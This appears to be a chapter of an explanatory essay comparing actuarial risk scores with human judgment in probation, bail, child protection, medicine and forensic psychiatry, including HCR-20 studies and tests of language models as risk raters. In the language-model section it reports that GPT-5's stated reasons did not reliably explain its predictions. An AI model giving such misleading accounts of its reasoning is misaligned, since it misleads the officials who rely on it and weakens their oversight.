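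Recht disagrees with Grove and Meehl about how much the fourth condition matters. A table that still gives 30% after the true rate has risen to 50% loses 0.04. Grove and Meehl argue that a changing world also misleads the expert, whose experience comes from the same past, and that simple equal weights hold up well. They recommend rechecking a formula every few years, which a clerk could do by tallying its hits and misses. Recht is more worried. He writes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy decays, while medical risk assessments may go unchanged for decades although they stop working within years. Agencies that bought a risk tool and never rechecked it cannot rely on Meehl's result.

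The fifth condition makes Recht uneasy. He calls the game "rigged" because once everyone has agreed to score forecasts by averages, the scoring method determines the best possible forecast, which is a statistic. That doesn't settle who will come closest to it, and in the example above an expert with real information won under the same scoring. Recht's stronger point is that the average leaves out things that matter to the individual. Someone facing a parole board cares more about his own case than about the board's record, and a judge or doctor may weigh benefits to that person that no table includes. Relying on rules for everything can also weaken the skill of the people who apply them.

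A rule that predicts better on average may not lead an agency to better decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) accepts that statistical predictions outperform clinical ones when both use the same facts about a patient, but argues that this alone does not prove doctors would decide better by following guidelines. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) adds that medical researchers tend to treat prediction as an end in itself, when its purpose is to help choose a treatment. That choice often depends on whether the risk is above some threshold.

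If a board refuses parole only when the risk exceeds 60%, it releases all 100 men whether it uses the table or the best-informed expert, so the expert's better Brier score doesn't affect any decision. If the threshold is 40%, a board using the table still releases all 100, and 30 reoffend. With the best-informed expert, it would hold 50 men, 25 of whom would have reoffended. With the expert who guesses at random, it would also hold 50, but only 15 of them would have reoffended.

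## When people may overrule the score

Most agencies that score offenders let their staff override the result. The usual defence of overrides is Meehl's broken-leg example, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. If an agency records both the tool's risk level and the level the official chose, researchers can check which predicted reoffending better.

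### How an override works

US federal probation officers supervise people on probation and people who have left prison. They score each person on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items on subjects such as criminal history, work, and drug and alcohol use. A total of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 is low/moderate, 10 to 12 is moderate, and 13 to 18 is high. Officers watch people in the higher categories more closely.

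*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) explains the rules for departing from the score. An officer who thinks the score overstates or understates someone's risk may choose another category. Judicial policy lists four groups for whom this is acceptable: people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. For any other reason, an officer can make a "discretionary" override but must justify it in full. A supervisor must approve every override, and under the policy overrides should be rare.

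Cohen and colleagues studied 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the score for 27,480 of them (10.6%), and in about 99% of those cases they raised the risk level. When officers overrode a low-risk score for a sex offence, they moved the person straight to the high-risk category 90% of the time.

In Ontario, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, found much the same pattern among 40,539 people. Staff overrode 15.4% of the scores and raised the level in 94.1% of those cases. Fear of blame may push officers towards higher levels, as it may push psychiatrists towards predicting violence. But overrides don't always raise the level. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 Canadians assessed with a related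 tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI). Staff overrode 237 scores (6.5%), lowering 144 and raising 93.

### Accuracy before and after

Probation overrides are easier to study than parole refusals because everyone on probation lives in the community and can be arrested. Among people with overrides, Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and adjusted risk levels predicted an arrest within two years.

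| Type of override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other groups named in the policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Every type of override made the forecasts less accurate. The figures cover only the one person in ten whose score an officer changed, so accuracy across the whole system fell by less.

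Overrides for sex offences did the most harm. Officers put 93% of people with sex offences in the top category, so a randomly chosen reoffender and non-reoffender from this group would have the same adjusted level about 88% of the time. The original scores had sorted them fairly well, with arrest rates of 6.5% in the low category, 16.2% in the low/moderate one and 25.0% in the moderate one. Police arrested 13.8% of those whom officers moved to the top category for a sex offence, below the 18.9% for everyone in the study.

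An officer could object that closer supervision prevented the crimes he had foreseen. Cohen and colleagues reply that the arrest rate among people with overrides was 15.0% under both sets of risk levels. This doesn't answer the objection, because both sets contain the same people and the rate had to be the same. It is more telling that the original scores still predicted arrests after officers had changed the risk levels. Police arrested 7.0% of the people who had scored low, 18.7% of the low/moderate group and 27.9% of the moderate group. If the low scorers had been as dangerous as the officers thought, supervision must have worked far better on them than on the others.

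Officers might also have been guarding against new sexual offences, which a count of all arrests would largely miss. In a Canadian study of 388 young offenders by Schmidt and colleagues, summarised by Cohen and colleagues, staff raised the risk level for 74% of those who had committed sexual offences and 41.6% of the others. The adjusted levels predicted violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending less well than the original ones.

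Orton and colleagues found that adjusted levels in Ontario also generally predicted reoffending less accurately, and that override use varied with gender, race and type of offence. An earlier Canadian study found that overrides reduced accuracy for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. The mildest result comes from Ohio, where staff overrode 7% of the scores of 11,008 young people, and the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Guay and Parent found that raising and lowering a level had different effects, but the AUC for all 237 overrides combined still fell.

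### The reasons officers gave

Cohen and colleagues also read the reasons officers recorded for 11,502 discretionary overrides. The most common was drug or alcohol problems (25.1%), and others included failure to comply with supervision (12.4%) and criminal history (9.6%). More than half of the reasons concerned things that the PCRA already measures. An officer who raises a man's level because of a drug problem that has already added to his score is counting that problem twice.

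Some reasons weren't predictions of reoffending. In 8.9% of cases, the officer mentioned that the person was under location monitoring, which makes more work for the officer but does not make the person more dangerous. So most of these overrides had little in common with the broken-leg example.

Cohen and colleagues still advise against banning overrides. Officers who could no longer override scores might supervise low-risk people more closely than their level requires, or adjust the item scores to get the total they wanted. Published guidance suggests overriding no more than 10% of scores, and perhaps no more than 2% or 3%. The federal system has since changed its policy on sex offenders, and officers must now finish a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level.

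### Defendants whom the judge did not release

A bail judge's decisions are harder to check because we can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selection problem, or the problem of selective labels.

Suppose that a strict judge sees 100 defendants with the same score. She releases 60, and 12 of them (20%) miss court or commit a crime. A researcher might assume that the 40 in jail would have failed at the same rate, which would add 8 failures for a total of 20. But the judge may have jailed people because of signs of risk that no database records, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case the assumption underestimates how many failures she prevented.

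Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City could avoid that assumption because cases went to judges at random. Suppose that a more lenient judge gets another 100 defendants with the same score, releases 80 of them, and 20 fail. The two groups should be alike, so the extra 20 releases led to 8 extra failures, a rate of 40%, and the strict judge was right to see these people as riskier. This reasoning assumes that the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge released. It doesn't cover the last 20 defendants, whom neither judge would release, and Kleinberg's team could only make assumptions about such people. The total number of failures among all 100 could be anywhere from 20, if none of these defendants would have failed, to 40, if all of them would have.

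According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges did worse than the algorithm from Kleinberg's team partly because the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. The team also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions, and in simulations the copy reduced crime more than the judges did. Goldberg's statistical copies of psychologists had also done better than the psychologists.

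### Judges who improve on the recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied what happens when judges depart from an algorithm's recommendation. They too relied on the random assignment of cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the 62 judges often overrode the recommendations, and a minority did better than the algorithm.

To find out how, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness, an out-of-state address and the pretrial officer's recommendation. They then trained a model to predict each judge's decisions. Adding the new facts improved the model's predictions for the successful judges but worsened them for the other judges. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The other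 judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which has little to do with misconduct before trial.

This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just 62 judges. To use it, a court would have to identify the good judges from their past records before giving them more freedom, and some good records are due to luck.

Judges may also depart from scores in ways that treat groups differently. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, which in 2003 introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders who could be spared prison. When judges departed from the tool's advice, an offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while black offenders received longer ones.

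### Correcting a faulty score

A score can also be wrong because a person or computer entered the wrong facts. Deliberately giving officials false scores in real cases would be unethical, but a computer fault once gave them false scores.

Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, based on government records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For some time a software fault caused certain records to be read as zero, so some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done.

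The staff had paid attention to the tool. Before its launch they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have flagged at 18 or above, and afterwards 71%. But they sometimes overruled it, and did so more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers' visits to the families supported these choices. The agency opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

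The staff could do this because they could see the same government records and had learned to read them before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after its launch would do as well. Even the experienced staff still investigated more than half of the families whom the screen had wrongly flagged. Most probation overrides also involve judging whether a formula has weighed correct records properly, which is much harder than spotting that a record is missing.

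Judges in Maryland faced a similar situation when clerical errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

### Information that the algorithm lacks

An expert may predict worse than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this and applied it to emergency doctors treating patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard scale, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, to estimate whether a patient will need urgent treatment. The researchers paired patients whose nine facts were nearly identical. They then repeatedly chose some pairs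 at random and swapped the doctors' decisions to admit the patient or send them home. If the doctors had relied only on the nine facts, the swaps would have made no difference on average. The real decisions fitted what later happened to the patients better than the swapped ones did, so the doctors must have noticed something else.

The scale was nevertheless more accurate overall, and simply adding the doctors' opinions to it barely helped. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), by the same team, used the records of 3,617 patients. The doctors admitted 86% of them, but only about 42% turned out to need it. Combining the doctors' decisions with a statistical model reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

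The doctors were more useful for some patients than for others. The team divided the patients into seven groups, within which no simple statistical model could identify those at higher risk. They considered a policy that left the decision to the doctor in one group and followed a fixed rule in the other six. The policy would have admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. It would also have admitted 97.4% of the patients who did need it, compared with 99.7% for the doctors. Under medical guidelines that last figure should be at least 99%, so a hospital could not adopt the policy as it stands. The gain may also be partly luck, because this was one of 2,187 possible policies and the researchers judged them all on the same 724 patients.

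Experts can sometimes help an algorithm even when they have no extra information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting collapsed lungs on the same 500 chest X-rays. Neither side was better overall. But among the 148 patients for whom every algorithm reported a collapse, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of those without one and missed 7% to 27% of those with one. The comparison may have favoured the humans, because the correct answer was the majority opinion of five other radiologists.

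A probation service could use the same approach if it kept records of its overrides and their results. It might find that officers improve on the score for one kind of case, and it could then allow overrides only there. Doctors have an advantage, though, because they can examine a patient's present condition, while an officer has to guess what someone will do over the next two years.

### What changed when courts adopted tools

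A tool that predicts better than judges will have little effect if judges ignore it. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendation made better predictions than people who did not, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

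In 2019, Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies of real agencies. After agencies adopted risk tools, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. With those reductions, an incarceration rate of 50% would fall to about 39%, and a reoffending rate of 30% would fall to about 27%. These would be worthwhile gains, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Many agencies adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change the tool produced.

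The first randomised trial in a working court avoided that difficulty. It covered 1,891 cases and randomly varied whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw it followed it 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes of each kind as judges who did not. This fits the finding from the same research that the tool alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did, since advice no better than the judge's own view is unlikely to improve it. The trial tested only one tool, and a better one might have had more effect.

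A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that it produced only a small increase in releases, which shrank as judges returned to their old habits. Virginia's sentencing tool also lost influence over time. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky found that the gap in detention between black and white defendants widened after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black.

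## Structured professional judgment

In structured professional judgment, an expert rates a person on a list of risk factors, then decides whether the person's overall risk is low, moderate or high. This decision, called the summary risk rating, is part of every assessment, whereas a probation officer's override of a score is an exception. In most comparisons, the summary risk rating has predicted violence about as accurately as an actuarial score. Researchers still disagree about whether it predicts violence better than adding up the ratings on the list.

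### Why clinicians wanted more than a score

Actuarial tools for violence were becoming available in the early 1990s, but hospitals had to do more than rank their patients by risk. A score does not explain why a patient attacked someone, who is in danger, or what staff could do about it. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* (Douglas, Ogloff and Hart, 2003) lists other criticisms of these tools: they may not work outside the group that supplied their data, they can leave out a factor that matters a great deal in one case, and their scores hardly change when a patient improves.

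In 1995, researchers in British Columbia published the first version of the HCR-20, which became the best-known tool for structured judgment. In *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, Guy (2008) described 16 such tools, including ones for stalkers, violent partners and children.

Supporters of actuarial tools answer some of these objections by noting that a hospital can take its forecast from an actuarial table and leave the plan to its clinicians. The main dispute is over whether a clinician who has worked through a structured list of risk factors can also make the forecast without losing accuracy.

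### The HCR-20, step by step

HCR stands for the three groups into which the tool's 20 factors fall: historical, clinical and risk management. Version 3 came out in 2013.

| Group | Period | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The past | Violence; other antisocial behaviour; relationships; employment; substance use; major mental disorder; personality disorder; traumatic experiences; violent attitudes; response to treatment or supervision |
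| Clinical | Recent months | Insight; violent thoughts or intentions; symptoms of major mental disorder; instability; response to treatment or supervision |
| Risk management | The months ahead | Professional services and plans; living situation; personal support; response to treatment or supervision; stress or coping |

Martin, an invented patient, is 34 and lives in a secure psychiatric hospital. Six years ago he stabbed a neighbour who he believed was pumping gas into his flat. The hospital is considering whether to discharge him.

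The evaluator first gathers information from the files, Martin and people who know him. She learns that he has schizophrenia, had stopped his medication two months before the stabbing, and was drinking heavily at the time. He had punched a stranger on a bus at 27, also after stopping his medication.

She then rates each factor as absent, possibly or partly present, or definitely present. Past violence, substance use and major mental disorder are definitely present. Current symptoms are absent, because the medication works. Lack of insight is partly present, since Martin accepts that he was ill but thinks he could now manage without medication. Problems with his living situation are also partly present, because he wants to move in with a brother who drinks.

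Next she rates how relevant each factor is to Martin's violence. He has hardly ever held a job, so employment problems are present, but she gives them low relevance because he has never been violent over work or money. She gives high relevance to his habit of stopping treatment.

The fourth step is the formulation, a written account of why this person might be violent. According to the manual, quoted in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* (Chevalier, 2017), the evaluator should "tell a story about an individual" and arrive at an individual theory of risk. Martin's formulation might be that he attacks people when he is psychotic and believes they are harming him, that the psychosis returns within weeks of stopping medication, and that he stops taking the medication when he drinks. Grove and Meehl would object that no social science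 has a theory good enough to support such an account.

The evaluator uses the formulation to imagine scenarios. In the most likely one, Martin starts drinking with his brother, skips his tablets and comes to suspect a new neighbour. In a second, he comes to suspect his brother. For each scenario, she considers how serious the harm would be, how soon it might happen and what the warning signs are.

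She then plans how to prevent them. Martin could have long-acting injections instead of tablets, so that a nurse knows at once if he misses a dose. He could live in supported housing instead of with his brother, take regular alcohol tests, and agree that his brother may ring the clinic if Martin begins to talk about gas.

Finally, the evaluator gives a summary risk rating, which Douglas and colleagues say should reflect how likely violence is and how much intervention the case needs, as well as how many factors are present. She might rate Martin's risk as moderate, or as high if he insisted on living with his brother and managing his own tablets.

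A second patient could have almost the same item ratings as Martin but have been violent only during robberies. Their total scores would match, yet injections would do little to reduce the second man's risk of violence. This is the best argument for structured professional judgment, though it is more about planning how to manage a patient's risk than about predicting violence.

A rating of "moderate" does not correspond to any percentage, so researchers can check whether the ratings rank people correctly but not whether they are calibrated. Ratings that assume a certain management plan are also hard to test, as is any forecast that staff act on, because their actions can change the outcome.

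### Adding up the items or judging them

Researchers can also use the HCR-20 as if it were an actuarial tool, by adding up the scores for its 20 factors. In Version 2, each factor scored 0, 1 or 2, so the total ranged from 0 to 40. If the clinician's judgment helps, the summary rating should predict violence better than this total, or at least improve a forecast based on it.

Douglas and colleagues tested this on 100 patients whom courts had found not guilty because of mental disorder and who left hospital in 1996 or 1997. Two clinicians who were also psychology graduate students used the patients' files to rate their condition at discharge. Other researchers, who did not know the ratings, checked convictions and clinical notes for later violence. Over an average of about three and a half years, 22 patients threatened, attempted or inflicted physical harm.

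The summary ratings had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the kind of violence. Douglas and colleagues then built a statistical model from the scores for the three groups of factors and added the summary rating. The rating improved the model's fit about as much as the three scores together had. They concluded that researchers should reconsider whether their warnings against clinical judgment apply when it is structured.

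Chevalier's figures for the same study look less impressive. The AUC was 0.67 for the total and 0.69 for the summary rating, a difference well within chance. The two results are compatible, because two forecasts can be equally accurate and still make partly different mistakes, in which case using both beats using either. If each correlates with the outcome at r, and they correlate with each other at c, the best combination of the two has a correlation of:

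r × √(2 ÷ (1 + c))

Suppose the total and the summary rating each correlate with violence at 0.30 and with each other at 0.7, which is typical of Chevalier's samples. Their combined correlation with violence is 0.30 × √(2 ÷ 1.7), or about 0.33. Adding the rating to the total therefore improves prediction slightly, by the same amount as adding the total to the rating.

Chevalier collected 69 samples, with 10,871 people in total, in which researchers had recorded both the total score and the summary rating on the HCR-20 or a similar tool. She also asked the researchers for unpublished figures. The total score and the summary rating predicted almost equally well.

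| Samples | Number | AUC of item total | AUC of summary rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Netherlands | 9 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Canada | 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| United States | 8 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Accuracy depended far more on the country than on whether the evaluator added up the items or made a judgment from them. The difference in accuracy between the total score and the evaluator's rating was statistically significant in only eight of the 69 samples, and about four such differences would be expected by chance. The rating was more accurate in five of the eight and the total in three.

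For 23 of the samples, Chevalier also had models that included both the total score and the summary rating. Among people with the same total, a rating one level higher, moderate instead of low or high instead of moderate, went with roughly double the odds of the outcome. The judgment therefore consistently added information, but not all of this should be credited to clinical insight. A plain total gives every item equal weight, so an evaluator could improve on it just by giving more weight to the most useful items, without noticing anything that is not on the list. A formula with better weights might do the same.

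A hospital that cared only about accurate prediction would therefore do best to combine the total score and the summary rating in one equation. The tools' designers instead recommend that the evaluator consider the items and then rely on the final judgment.

### Why the reviews disagree

Guy pooled 113 reports on structured professional judgment. In the 44 samples where researchers had used both a structured tool and an actuarial one, neither was clearly better. Structured tools did best when researchers used the summary ratings, as the designers intended. A 2011 review of 68 studies by Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Seena Fazel also found the two approaches about equally accurate, though the SAVRY, a structured tool for young offenders, was more accurate than the comparable actuarial tools. But Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 review of sexual offending found that the summary ratings predicted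 reoffending less accurately than either the actuarial tools or the total scores from the same structured tool.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each reviewer counted as structured judgment. Chevalier points out that Guy averaged the total score and the clinician's summary rating within each sample, which hides any difference between them. Singh's team did not report the two separately either, and five of their 27 samples of structured tools had only totals. A study that uses the total and ignores the summary rating is testing the items as an actuarial tool.

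Single studies are also too small to settle whether the summary rating or the total score predicts better. In many of Chevalier's samples, the margin of error around an AUC was more than 0.10 in either direction, so results vary widely. One study of the SAVRY gave 0.89 for the rating and 0.70 for the total, while a large study of the HCR-20 gave 0.58 for the rating and 0.68 for the total. A review that covers only a few studies can therefore favor either one. The structured tool in the 2009 review was the SVR-20, which is for sexual violence. In all three of Chevalier's samples that used it, the rating had a slightly higher AUC than the total.

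The rating's result relative to the total tended to be lower in larger samples, falling by about 0.01 for every 100 more people. One possible reason is that careful raters with time to think are easier to find for a study of 60 patients than for one of 600.

The results also differ by instrument. Several studies of the HCR-20 found that the summary rating improved prediction beyond the total score, while three studies of the SAVRY found that it did not. Even matching the total score is a better result than that of overrides, which usually made forecasts less accurate. The trained raters in these studies, unlike probation officers, mostly had no reason to fear blame for a low rating.

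Stephen Hart, who co-wrote the HCR-20, took part in a 2020 study of a related tool, the Risk for Sexual Violence Protocol. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* summarises the study, but its title overstates the results. Research assistants rated 100 men who had completed community treatment for sexual offending, and followed their records for ten years. The summary ratings, the total scores and Static-99R all predicted new sexual violence about equally well. The protocol still has no cut-off scores, on the ground that a man with few risk factors may be very dangerous. That can happen, but if evaluators were good at finding such men, their summary ratings should have predicted new sexual violence better than the total scores did.

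The same researchers sensibly conclude that one tool of either kind is enough if a court asks only how likely a man is to reoffend. If the court also wants a plan for managing him, the structured tool serves both purposes.

### Studies by the tools' own authors

Tool designers sell manuals and training, and work as expert witnesses. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, asked whether designers report better results for their own tools. They gathered 83 studies, covering 30,165 people, of nine common tools, four for structured judgment and five they classed as actuarial.

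Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool rates someone who reoffends as moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for someone who does not. The ratio was 6.22 when one of the tool's designers was among a study's authors and 3.08 when none was. If a tool rates half of the people who do not reoffend as moderate or high risk, a ratio of 3.08 means that it gives such a rating to 75% of those who do, and a ratio of 6.22 means 86%.

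Designers may train raters better and follow the manual more closely, so their results may show how well the tool can work when used properly. They may also leave disappointing results unpublished. The effect appeared in journal articles but not in theses and government reports, which fits selective publication, although there were few unpublished studies by designers. Singh and colleagues also note that designers tend to test a tool on the kind of people it was made for. When they adjusted for type of offence, ethnicity and age, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance, and it disappeared when they grouped moderate ratings with low ones. Only 12 samples in the comparison came from designers' studies.

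The case for structured judgment relies more than most on studies by the tools' own designers. Douglas and Hart helped to write Version 2 of the HCR-20, which they tested in 2003. They also supervised the thesis of Guy, who looked for evidence that tools perform better in studies by their designers and found none. The other review that found no such effect came from the team that developed the VRAG, an actuarial tool. Designers or translators of tools worked on 25 of the 83 studies. None of the 25 disclosed this, though six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures.

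The authorship effect does not explain why structured tools perform as well as actuarial ones. Among studies by independent teams, the ratio was 5.07 for structured tools and 2.56 for actuarial ones, a statistically significant advantage. I would not put much weight on the size of that advantage, because nearly a third of the independent actuarial samples used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a personality measure that its author did not design to predict crime.

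### Ratings in everyday practice

Researchers usually give their raters more training, more complete files and more time than raters get on a busy ward. In 15 of Chevalier's samples, where the ratings came from everyday practice, the AUC was 0.65 for totals and 0.66 for summary ratings. Both figures were 0.71 in the samples rated for research.

Agreement between raters is a weak point even under good conditions. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, two raters both assessed 50 of the patients and gave 35 of them the same summary rating. They never disagreed by two levels. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For individual items, agreement was mostly 0.70 or higher for the historical factors, between 0.34 and 0.69 for the clinical ones, and between 0.01 and 0.54 for the risk management ones. The raters agreed least about the person's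 future circumstances, which a management plan has to address. They worked from files, which made this harder because they could not ask a patient where he planned to live.

Minoudis, Freestone and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3 risk factors*, had trained clinicians rate the factors in a more detailed way for 225 offenders in prisons and forensic hospitals. The items were at least as consistent with one another as under the standard procedure, but this doesn't show whether two clinicians would give the same patient the same ratings.

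### Violent extremists

An actuarial table needs data on hundreds of people with known outcomes, and very few convicted terrorists commit another attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people the police are watching will carry out an attack, and a tool flags 70% of those 10 and 30% of the rest. It would flag 7 attackers and 297 other people, so about 98% of those flagged would not carry out an attack.

Much of the research on extremists looked for traits that attackers have in common without checking how many peaceful people share them. Holding radical opinions, joining a group and killing someone are different outcomes and may have different causes. Several scholars therefore recommended structured professional judgment for extremists, and most of the tools in use are of this kind.

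*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for these tools up to the end of 2021. It covers 20 studies with 1,106 people, which tested five structured tools and one actuarial scale. All the studies were retrospective, so the researchers already knew who had become violent, and nearly all of them compiled their samples from public sources such as news reports and biographies.

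The strongest result was for the TRAP-18, a list of 18 warning signs. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with the outcomes, though this varied widely between studies. An AUC of 0.70, typical of tools for ordinary violence, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 even when half of the people studied are violent. Terrorism is unlikely to be so much easier to predict. Journalists search an attacker's past far more thoroughly than that of someone who did nothing, so they find more warning signs, and a rater who knows the outcome may see them more readily.

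Raters also agreed less outside research settings. Agreement was between 0.76 and 0.93 in research, but one of the two field studies found values as low as 0.47 for some ratings.

The arguments against an actuarial tool for extremists have weakened somewhat. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis which found that similar factors predicted both radical attitudes and violent acts, and that psychological traits familiar from research on ordinary violence mattered more than social background. Another study found that risk factors for extremist attacks add up, as a score assumes. But neither study provides the outcome data needed to build a good actuarial table, and without such data nobody knows how accurate professional judgments are either. The reviewers reasonably advise using the existing tools as checklists and never as the only basis for an important security decision.

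### Language models as raters

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a case file and fill in a structured assessment. Like clinicians, they can take in unstructured text, but they do not get tired or bored.

Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, gave ten invented cases to three criminologists and to the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024. The criminologists had at least eight years of experience and were certified to use the HCR-20. The models received general instructions to act as a clinical criminologist but not the HCR-20 manual. The criminologists and the models rated the overall risk from 1 to 5.

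| Raters | Average rating | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Three criminologists | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| Three language models | 3.4 | 0.79 |

The models gave more weight than the criminologists did to past violence, drug use and mental disorder, and more often recommended intensive treatment. The criminologists paid more attention to recent improvement and more often suggested a gradual return to the community. In one case, a criminologist noted that a patient had controlled his impulses much better over the past six months, while Claude's assessment cited his recurring violence.

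Because the cases were invented, there are no outcomes to show whether the models were too harsh or the criminologists too hopeful. The models' closer agreement is not evidence of accuracy, since companies train them on much of the same text and they may share the same mistakes. The published figures also have a problem, because Farber reports that 15% of the criminologists' 30 ratings were at the lowest level, which would be four and a half ratings.

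Tests on real people with known outcomes are more informative. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked how likely each prisoner was to be rearrested. They compared the answers with those of a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 facts from official records. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted better than the trained model, without training for this task.

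This result is striking, but the sample was only 113 hearings, and the best of seven models will have scored well partly by luck. Unlike in Meehl's comparison, the two sides also had different information: GPT-5 read what the prisoner said at the hearing, while the trained model had only the records. GPT-5's success may therefore show that hearings contain useful facts that the Pennsylvania parole interviewers, whose ratings predicted almost nothing, could not use.

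Language models can also write the account that structured judgment requires. *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* describes a prototype that rates the TRAP-18's warning signs, justifies each rating, estimates a probability and writes a formulation. Its ratings closely matched those of human raters on the signs that tend to appear shortly before an attack. But no one has shown that human ratings on the TRAP-18 predict attacks, so this agreement is little evidence that the prototype's predictions are accurate.

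The written accounts need to be checked separately from the predictions. Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions, so a parole board that read them could be misled about why the model predicted that a prisoner would be dangerous. Human evaluators' accounts may have the same problem. The HCR-20 studies described above tested whether the summary rating predicted violence, not whether the formulation behind it was true.

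## What a risk score says about one person

A parole board cannot tell from the label "high risk" alone how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. It also needs to know the base rate among prisoners like him and whether the percentages in the risk tool's manual are accurate for its own prisoners. Even an accurate percentage describes a group of past offenders, and researchers have argued for years about what it means for one person.

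### The same label at two base rates

The tool in the earlier base-rate example labelled 70% of future reoffenders and 30% of everyone else as high risk. The table also includes the people the tool labelled low risk, and compares an agency whose clients seldom reoffend with one whose clients often do.

| Of 1,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 340 | 460 |
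| Of these, reoffend | 70 (21%) | 280 (61%) |
| Labelled low risk | 660 | 540 |
| Of these, do not reoffend | 630 (95%) | 420 (78%) |

The tool works equally well for both agencies. A high-risk label multiplies the odds of reoffending by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, whatever the odds were before. At the first agency, where 10% of clients reoffend, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2.3:9, a 21% chance. At the second, where 40% reoffend, they rise from 4:6 to 9.3:6, a 61% chance. A low-risk label divides the odds by the same 2.3. At the first agency, 95% of low-risk clients do not reoffend, compared with 90% of all its clients.

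### What happened to people with each label

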